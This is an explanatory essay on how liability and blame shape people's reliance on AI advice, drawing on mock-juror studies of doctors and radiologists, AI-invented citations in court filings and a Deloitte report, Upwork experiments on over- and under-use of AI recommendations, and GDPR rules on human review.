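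The bank experiments fit this idea, because participants gave a larger share of the blame to the person beside the AI without any evidence that the person had done something wrong. Some of the mock jurors treated the AI's user in much the same way. When jurors moved fault to the victim, the effect was arguably worse, because the person who serves as a crumple zone was at least operating the machine.

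The same organization can have both a crumple zone and cover. A manager may be able to blame the software for a bad policy while a caseworker gets the blame for approving one of its results. The caseworker's safest response depends on how people judge those who overrule the software. Researchers have studied this mostly with doctors.

### Doctors who overrule the AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 American adults in 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and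 colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose, since that leaves only the AI's advice to explain the difference.

| Survey and dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
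| US 2020, standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US 2020, unusual dose | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US 2023, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| US 2023, unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |

Participants judged doctors more reasonable when the AI had agreed with them, whichever dose the patient got. This agreement had a larger effect than giving the standard dose, which raised ratings by 0.68 points in the first survey and 0.29 in the second. Participants also judged doctors who had followed harmful advice more leniently than those who had rejected advice that might have helped. But the benefit of the AI's agreement shrank by about two thirds between the surveys, so the 2020 figures may no longer hold.

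Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. They rated accepting the AI's advice to give the standard dose at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, Americans, German doctors and the German public all rated accepting and rejecting its advice about the same. A doctor who wants to avoid liability therefore has a clear reason to follow an AI's conventional advice, but much more freedom when the advice is unusual.

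These surveys always included an AI, so they cannot show whether a doctor would be safer from blame without one. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues examined this in a 2025 study of how more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), people saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality that the AI had found. Bernstein warned that radiologists could be worse off in that case than if they had missed it without AI. Mock jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI, and when the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

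In 2026, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested a remedy in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In their scenario, a patient comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags bleeding, but the radiologist sees none. The patient then gets t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding much worse, and suffers permanent brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did.

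The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Participants were apparently more willing to excuse it when the radiologist had first done an independent reading, perhaps because this showed that the radiologist had done more than glance at the AI's result and dismiss it.

### When following the AI is safer for the doctor than for the patient

In the experiments, the patient has already been harmed, but a radiologist deciding whether to overrule the AI also has to consider how likely each kind of harm is.

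Suppose the AI flags bleeding in a stroke patient, but the radiologist correctly judges that the chance of bleeding is only 5 percent. If the radiologist overrules the AI, the patient gets the drug, which we assume causes harm if there is bleeding. If the radiologist follows the AI, the patient doesn't get the drug, and we assume this harms 8 percent of such patients because their clots remain. Overruling the AI is therefore better for the patient. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, that the radiologist would lose 40 percent of the cases about withheld drugs, and that the figures from the 2026 experiment give the chance of losing cases about drugs that were given.

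| Radiologist's decision | Chance of harm | Chance of losing if harm occurs | Overall chance of losing a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Overrules it after one reading | 5% | 74.7% | 3.7% |
| Overrules it after an independent first reading | 5% | 52.9% | 2.6% |

With a single reading, following the AI is safer for the radiologist but more dangerous for the patient. Liability causes over-delegation here, because the radiologist has good evidence against the AI's result but a legal reason to ignore that evidence. The independent first reading makes overruling the AI safer for both, but it takes extra time, and hospitals often buy these systems to save time. AJMC (2026), a managed-care news outlet, noted that it is also unknown whether the second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

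Grayson Baird, who worked on the 2026 study, argues in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that radiologists are under pressure to go along with the AI, because anyone who overrules it and is wrong can expect that to be raised in court. Outside radiology, Ozer and colleagues cite a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would probably not go against an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. Deferring every time would commit the school to acting on every false alarm, though it may be a sensible precaution in an individual case.

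Evidence from real court cases is missing. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI, and none of the experimental papers cites a verdict against a doctor for overruling an AI. The legal incentive to defer to AI is therefore a prediction. It could still affect doctors before there is such a verdict, since most malpractice claims settle out of court, and hospitals and insurers base their rules on what they expect a jury to do.

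Even a large number of verdicts would give a one-sided picture. When a radiologist correctly overrules the AI, the patient is healthy and there is no lawsuit, so jurors would see only the overrides that went wrong. A hospital could correct for this by recording every disagreement and its outcome. Together with the AI's error rate, that record would help a jury judge whether overruling the AI had been reasonable. The hospital could also use it to check whether its radiologists overrule the AI too often or too seldom.

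## Invented citations in court filings and a government report

Lawyers, consultants and even judges' staff have put sources invented by AI into important documents, even though checking them would have been easy and almost certain to expose the error. A lawyer can look up a case cited by an AI and know within a couple of minutes whether it exists, while a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a brain scan may have no quick way to find out who is right.

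The systems here are large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. They learn from data and do not follow fixed rules.

### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a huge amount of text. References follow strict patterns: a court citation gives two parties, a year, a court and a page number, and an article citation gives an author, a journal and a volume. A model can fill in these patterns with likely words even if the work doesn't exist. One invented book cited in a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government was attributed to a real law professor and a real publisher, and its title resembled those of her blog posts. A reader could have discovered the invention by searching for the book, but not by reading the footnote carefully.

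Some legal research tools search a database of real cases and give the results to the model, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in such tools. These rates include answers that misdescribed real sources, so the rate of wholly invented cases was lower.

### How many cases there are, and who files them

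Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, compiles the main public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually false citations (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed were in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). This does not show that Americans are more careless, because American court records are easier to search.

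Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The pattern is similar in Britain, where *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. But lawyers also cite invented cases. In one 2026 case, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). In another, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales*).

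Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations. The database omits filings in which a lawyer used AI and every citation was real, as well as false citations that nobody noticed. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". A court could estimate the share by checking every citation in a few hundred randomly chosen filings, but it would also have to find out which filings were written with AI.

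### What courts have done about it

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to a database of federal cases, used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's summary, Castel punished them for standing by the fake cases as well as for citing them.

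Other outcomes vary widely. In 2023, an Australian court dismissed the appeal of a man who represented himself and cited fictitious authorities, but did not fine him. A court in Maine dismissed a complaint and ordered the person who filed it to pay the other side's costs. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines had not been enough to deter others. One of the three had added citations from ChatGPT to filings a colleague had drafted, and nobody had looked them up.

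In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings.

Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew an order containing serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity in the other, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Wingate now has staff print every cited case and attach it to the draft, which, unlike a signature, shows that someone has looked the cases up.

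### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review software that automatically imposes penalties, such as pausing payments, on people receiving benefits. The report appeared in July 2025, and Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, soon noticed multiple errors. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes how Deloitte later deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte also deleted an invented quotation from Amato, one of the court cases that ended Robodebt. In the quotation, a judge explained that the "burden rests on the decision-maker" to be satisfied that a debt is owed, but the court's actual orders contain no such statement.

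Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that after a journalist asked about the references on August 22, Deloitte planned to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It then sent the department a list of corrections. Six footnotes had cited different pages of one nonexistent book, and Deloitte replaced all six with the same real book chapter. It replaced an invented article about welfare rules with a real one about the office of Australia's information commissioner. The original claims were presumably not based on these replacement works, or someone would have known their titles.

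Deloitte gave a fuller explanation on September 2 in a letter to the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing. Its staff had asked AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of the Amato case. They had all received training on the limits of such tools and the need to check output against the sources. Deloitte said staff had reviewed the output but missed some errors. Six weeks later, its chief executive apologized to the employment department and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", according to a letter from Deloitte (2025).

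The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had approved AI only for analyzing the software's code. On September 8, it complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte added a note about AI to the corrected report, but only about the approved code analysis, not the citations. Rudge concluded from the note that AI had done the core analysis and that nobody could trust the recommendations. The letters support a narrower criticism, because the department knew about the code analysis and kept the recommendations. But readers could no longer tell which of the report's legal arguments came from sources that somebody had read.

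The contract made the final payment conditional on a report that met professional quality standards, so the department demanded that payment back. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22 percent of the price. It had also broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. In December 2025, *The Australian Financial Review* reported that the partner responsible was leaving and that the Department of Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025)). The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) mentions no reported breaches of the code, but its figures cover only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million.

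A Canadian province had similar trouble with a Deloitte report that cost nearly $1.6 million. A professor named as co-author of one cited article said the article was entirely fabricated, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

### Why neither side looked the references up

A consulting firm on a fixed fee earns the same whatever it concludes, unlike the vendors in Medicare's WISeR program. It also earns the same however many hours the work takes, so it keeps whatever it saves on labor. This gives it an incentive to do less work on parts of the report that the buyer is unlikely to examine, such as the footnotes, which few buyers read. Hourly billing would let the firm charge for checking the footnotes, but it would also reward slow work.

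The buyer also has a reason not to check the work, because it pays a well-known firm partly so that its own staff won't have to redo it. The employment department told Deloitte that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". On July 1, three days before the final report was due, a department official did send Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. But the invented books had no links, so checking links could not reveal them.

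After the journalist's questions, department staff looked up every reference and could not find the sources for around 20 citations, including several repeats. The main report had 141 footnotes, so checking them at two minutes each would have taken about five hours. At A$300 an hour for staff time, that would have cost Deloitte about A$1,500. The refund alone was 65 times as much, so the check was worthwhile if the firm saw even a 1.5 percent chance of having to repay that sum.

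The finance department has since changed its standard contract documents for consultants. According to an email released by the Department of Finance, an agency must now either refuse or allow the use of AI. If it allows AI, the consultant must use only approved systems, check their output and keep detailed records. The Oberon Review reported that the government also planned a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. The record-keeping requirement is probably the more useful change, provided that someone at the agency asks to see the records.

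### What an hour of checking is worth

Suppose a lawyer has agreed a fixed fee for a filing with 30 citations. Looking up each one takes two minutes, so checking them all takes an hour that she could spend on work worth $200. Suppose also that 5 percent of such filings contain an invented case, that her check would always find it, and that replacing it takes another hour. The check then costs her $210 on average, because she needs the second hour one time in 20.

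If she skips it and someone discovers a fake case, she pays $5,000, the total that the lawyers and their firm paid in Mata. Her client loses $50,000 because the judge stops believing the rest of the argument. All of these figures except the $5,000 and the two minutes are invented.

| Chance that someone discovers a fake case | Lawyer's expected loss from skipping the check | Client's expected loss |
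|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | $250 |
| 50% | $125 | $1,250 |
| 90% | $225 | $2,250 |

The lawyer gains by skipping the check unless the chance of discovery is above 84 percent. The client would want the check if that chance were above about 8 percent, even if they had to pay the $210. Between those two figures, skipping the check benefits the lawyer and harms the client.

A lawyer usually loses more than the fine, though. If the publicity also loses her $20,000 worth of business, she should check whenever the chance of discovery exceeds about 17 percent. The chance is probably higher than that in court, because the other side has a strong interest in finding mistakes. She would then skip the check only if she underestimated the risk. If she believes that one filing in 200 contains a fake case, when the true figure is one in 20, she would calculate an expected loss of only about $63, assuming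 a 50 percent chance of discovery.

A consultant's report has no opponent whose job is to attack it. The errors in Deloitte's report were found by an academic who knew the field and worked at the same university as the professor to whom the report had attributed invented books. A junior consultant finishing the footnotes could reasonably have thought that nobody would check them, and would not have had to pay any of the refund.

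### Other explanations

This calculation doesn't fit most of the people who file false citations, because they represent themselves. They bear the whole loss if the case fails, so they have a strong reason to check. Many of them probably don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, or where to look one up. Ignorance was also a plausible excuse for lawyers in early 2023. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled that he had expected the publicity around Mata to protect other professionals from the same mistake. More than 2,000 cases have followed, which suggests that it did not protect enough of them.

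Ignorance explains much less when people have been trained, as Deloitte's staff had been. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still had to pay $2,500 over a filing with false quotations. After learning that the quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. Correcting the account would have taken much more work than finding the error, because he would have had to read the decisions and perhaps give up part of his argument. Some people may also not realize that they are using AI. The British prosecutor's invented case apparently came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search.

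Trained people can still trust a tool too much. When a tool gets 29 citations right, its user has little reason to doubt the thirtieth, and each check that finds no error makes the next one feel more like a waste of time. Workload matters too, but it is a better excuse for not reading 30 judgments than for not checking that they exist. The employment department allowed three days to finish Deloitte's report, which was enough time for five hours of searching.

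When several people work on a document, each may assume that another has checked it. The London solicitor relied on his client, the Alabama lawyers relied on their colleague, and the Australian department relied on Deloitte. In these cases, whoever signed or accepted the document had not produced the citations, and whoever had produced them could expect someone else to review them. This seems to me the best explanation for the failures in organizations, although no study has compared it with the others. A firm can address the problem by naming one person who must attach a copy of every source, as Wingate's staff now do.

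### Better models and automatic checks

Charlotin's count of cases involving invented citations fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes largely to better models and tools. The real decline may be smaller, because he often learns of decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November, but by then it listed only 117 from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must date from before October.

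Checking citations has also become easier. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records, and Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker. Such tools cut the hour of checking in the example to a few minutes, so a lawyer has hardly any reason to skip it. One US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

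These tools help less when the case is real but does not support the argument, as in the filing that Brinsa describes, because someone has to read the decision. Reading 30 decisions at 20 minutes each takes ten hours, so the same lawyer would give up $2,000 worth of other work to find errors that her opponent is less likely to notice. She therefore has a much stronger incentive to skip this check than the check for invented cases. As models stop inventing cases, these errors will make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

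## Experiments on following AI advice too much and too little

A lawyer who cites a case invented by a language model in a court filing has trusted the model too much. People who check an AI's work can make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer, as most bail judges did in the mid-Atlantic court. Experiments can measure both mistakes because the researchers know the correct answer to every question.

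### Measuring both mistakes

Suppose a caseworker decides 100 benefit claims, each valid or invalid. She gets a recommendation on each from a system that is right 80 percent of the time.

| | She follows it | She overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation (80 claims) | 72 right decisions | 8 wrong decisions |
| Wrong recommendation (20 claims) | 12 wrong decisions | 8 right decisions |

She accepts 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 60 percent, and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, or 10 percent. Her eight harmful overrides cancel out her eight useful ones, so she gets 80 claims right, the same number the system would have got right without her. The percentages alone make excessive trust look like her main problem.

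A third measure compares her result with the best anyone could have achieved with the same recommendations and files. Suppose the payslips reveal ten of the system's 20 errors, and nobody could detect the other ten. The best possible result is then 90, ten more than hers. She fell short by missing two of the errors that the payslips revealed and overruling eight correct recommendations, so warning her to be more suspicious of the system could easily make her results worse.

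### Officials and advice that suits them

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran an early test of automation bias in public administration. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. For some the prediction came from an algorithm, and for others from a human expert. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the human expert, although they may have trusted both too much.

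In a second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this selective pattern when they repeated the study with Dutch civil servants. They ran that study shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits, and the scandal may have made officials more careful.

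*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. *‘Just like I thought’* concludes that officers may correct a faulty system, but that their own biases may persist even when the system is fair.

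An agency cannot tell whether its staff have good reasons for overruling a system just by counting how often they do it. Two officers might both follow the system 80 percent of the time, one rejecting 20 recommendations out of 100 because the file contradicts them and the other rejecting 20 because they contradict a hunch.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Grimon and Mills in which child protection workers made better decisions about whether to send an investigator to a family when they had an algorithm's recommendations. Managers encouraged the workers to consult the tool in team meetings. The workers learned in training that it used only the family's background, while they alone knew the details of the call reporting the family, so they had a specific reason to disagree with it. Radiologists in a 2023 study that Almog also cites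 did no better on average with AI predictions, partly because they were overconfident.

### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that people follow an AI less when somebody is watching. If they mainly feared blame for overruling it, they should follow it more. Almog hired 450 freelancers through the online job market Upwork to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. Each worker chose a category, then saw a machine-learning model's recommendation and could switch if the two differed. Almog told all the workers, truthfully, that the model was right 85 percent of the time.

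A personnel specialist then scored the workers, who had a chance at a second job at double the pay. For a third of them, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

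The online experiment in Almog's other paper gave 220 people the same task, with a bonus that depended only on accuracy. Afterwards, everyone joined a video call of a minute or two to hear whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

| | Upwork: AI use hidden | Upwork: AI use visible | Online: AI use not discussed | Online: AI use discussed |
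|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Seconds spent on whether to switch | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

In both experiments, people who expected someone to look at their AI use switched answers less often and got fewer right. The small differences in first answers and time taken could be due to chance. On Upwork, workers got about 0.6 fewer answers right for each recommendation they gave up (2.7 ÷ 4.3).

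Almog also tested whether the workers whose AI use was visible had become better at choosing which advice to reject. He took the workers whose AI use was hidden and undid 14 percent of their switches at random, to match the visible group's lower rate. Their gain from the AI's advice dropped from 23.8 points to 20.4. The visible group had gained 20.3, so they chose their extra rejections about as well as chance would have.

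The online participants were worse than the Upwork workers at recognizing the pictures, but their final answers were slightly more accurate. When their AI use was not under discussion, they switched to the AI's answer in 79 percent of disagreements, compared with 64 percent for the Upwork workers. The two groups differed in other ways, but the comparison fits the idea that experienced workers lost accuracy by keeping their own answers.

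Almog's model gives a rule for using the advice well. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below the AI's accuracy, here 85 percent. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on the AI, she switches only when her confidence is below

κ − λ

where κ ("kappa") is the AI's accuracy and λ ("lambda") is the expected penalty for relying on it, measured in accuracy.

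Almog also estimated how large such a penalty might be. Some of the workers who returned for the second job rated 20 others, and earned more if the person they were later paired with was accurate. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a rating by about one point, and an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. If a worker expected to be rated this way, λ would be 0.36 and her threshold would fall from 85 to 49 percent. She would then keep an answer she was 60 percent sure of, although the AI is right far more often. Almog did not measure what each worker expected, so this example only illustrates how a modest penalty can lead workers to reject good advice.

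The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose one strength to emphasize in public feedback on their work. Of those who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8 percent chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9 percent of those whose AI use was hidden.

UnitedHealth's case managers faced the reverse penalty because their targets rewarded them for staying close to the prediction. In Almog's model, λ is then negative and the threshold rises above the AI's accuracy, so employees follow the system even when their own evidence is better. Employers who judge people on how often they agree with the software can therefore lead them to follow it too much or too little.

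### Regret after relying on an AI

People may also avoid an AI because they expect to feel worse if it fails. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis, with help available from either a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT. Participants were first told which of the two their colleagues or their manager usually asked. They were then told which one they had chosen in the story and that the client was disappointed.

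| Average regret on a 5-point scale | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually ask the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Asked the AI | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Overall, asking the AI raised regret by 0.89 points compared with asking the analyst, after adjusting for age, sex and education. Going against what others did raised it by only 0.25 points. The gap between AI and analyst was 1.14 points where asking the analyst was normal and about 0.62 where using AI was normal. Whether participants had watched their colleagues or their manager made no significant difference.

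In their written answers, some participants shifted the blame to the analyst. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to blame a tool, which leaves them with more of the responsibility. If so, a human adviser relieves people of more blame than a machine does, at least in their own minds. The puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite, but there an outsider handed out the rewards. Participants in the consulting story did not make the choice themselves, and every story ended badly, so the study cannot show how often such regret would stop someone from using an AI.

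These results suggest that fear of blame pushes people towards whichever choice will look normal to those who judge them, which is not always delegation. In Kentucky, state law had made following the recommendation the normal choice. Almog's freelancers apparently thought that a client was paying for their judgment. As more workplaces treat AI advice as standard, reluctance to follow it may shrink and pressure to do so may grow, although regret was higher after using AI even where everybody did.

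### Accountability, pay and time

Employers can change what they hold people accountable for. In the Upwork experiment, adding information about how workers had reached their answers hardly increased checking. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds, or 10 percent, longer on their first answer, which could be chance. Their first answers were no better, and they spent no more time deciding whether to switch. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good record made no difference either. Some said it only raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

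This is evidence for judging people by results, but it comes from a task where every answer is plainly right or wrong and where the AI beat every worker. A benefits agency rarely learns which of its refusals were mistakes, so it has to judge caseworkers by their process. It could record whether a caseworker opened the payslips instead of how often she disagreed with the system. Almog's evaluators saw only how often workers disagreed with the AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about recording whether they checked the documents.

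The online participants worried about their image even though they were paid for accuracy. They earned a $5 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was right, so the 2.7-point drop in accuracy cost them about 14 cents each on average. A larger bonus might have changed their behavior. Both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how much it increased checking.

Neither experiment varied time limits or workload, so there is even less evidence about their effects. Online participants who took ten seconds longer over their first answer were right slightly less often, even for equally blurred pictures. But Almog had deliberately chosen a task in which extra effort achieves little, whereas a caseworker with another ten minutes can find the payslip that proves the system wrong. The results therefore give agencies no reason to tighten quotas, and they don't show how many checks a tight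 quota prevents.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

How far people should follow an AI depends on its accuracy, and in some medical tests AI is now far more accurate than general doctors. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that is also the subject of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system uses language models, and its several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, as a panel of doctors might.

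The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system was right in 83 percent of them. General practitioners and internists were right in 36 percent with access to textbooks and internet searches, and in 22 percent without it, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases based on emergency department records, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors scored 47 percent.

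Much of the improvement in Microsoft's AI diagnostic system came from better underlying models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). A hospital that decides how much to trust such a system would therefore have to reconsider whenever the model changes.

These differences are large, and the study answers part of an earlier objection. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized a previous version of the test, in which 21 doctors without textbooks or colleagues scored 20 percent. Letting one group look things up in the new study added 14 points, which shows how much the conditions matter. The study still did not include specialists, though hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team.

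Simulated cases leave out other difficulties. A published case has a known diagnosis and a simulated patient answers from a written record, while a real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or have nothing seriously wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could start to answer that question.

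Medical AI is rarely tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for studies of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The others may work well, but a hospital that buys one is relying mostly on tests of accuracy.

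### When human review adds errors

Even if a system is as accurate in practice as in the test, someone has to decide whether a person should be able to overrule it. A review makes the results more accurate only if

(1 − p) × c > p × r

- p is the share of cases the system gets right.
- c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects.
- r is the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

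The caseworker with 100 claims was exactly at the point where the two sides are equal. As the system improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so the reviewer has to be more careful about overruling it. Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the system's errors:

| System's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
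|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17.5 | 27% |
| 83% | 8.5 | 10% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

A doctor who is right in 36 percent of very hard cases will probably not correct half of MAI-DxO's errors. MAI-DxO makes 17 errors in 100 cases, and a doctor who corrected 36 percent of them would fix about six. The results would then be worse overall if the doctor also wrongly overruled more than six of the 83 right diagnoses. Even 36 percent may be too high an estimate, since the cases MAI-DxO gets wrong are probably also hard for the doctor.

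On Upwork, human review added errors. The AI alone would have got 85 percent of the pictures right, but when workers made the final choice, accuracy was 79.1 percent if their AI use was hidden and 76.4 percent if it was visible. About a quarter of the workers matched or beat the AI's accuracy when their AI use was hidden, and 18.5 percent did when it was visible. Almog's figures imply that a good reviewer could still have improved on the AI, since a worker who always picked the better of the two answers would have scored between 88 and 94 percent.

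Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If a system's error does twice as much harm as one the reviewer introduces, the reviewer can spoil up to two right answers for every error they correct without adding to the total harm. A doctor who orders one unnecessary scan for every cancer they catch that the system missed is doing a good job, although the number of errors stays the same.

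Accuracy also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 5 percent of its right answers. If she reviews all of 100 cases, she corrects 2.5 errors and introduces 4.75, so accuracy falls to about 93 percent. But suppose four of the five errors are among 20 cases in which the system lacked a document that the reviewer has. If she reviews only those 20, she corrects two errors and introduces 0.8, so accuracy rises to about 96 percent with a fifth of the work.

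## Laws that require human review or assign fault

Many laws on human review of automated decisions require only that a person take part. Such a rule may lead to a real check or just add a signature to the file. Other laws change who pays for the harm when nobody checked the decision, without regulating the review itself.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by learned models. An organization can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly agrees. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human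 intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank can have a clerk click "approve" and say that a person decided. To prevent this, European data protection authorities state in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. But the guidance sets no minimum time. An organization with 100,000 refusals a year needs about 18 full-time employees to spend 20 minutes on each, and less than one to spend a minute on each. The customer cannot tell from the refusal letter how long the reviewer spent.

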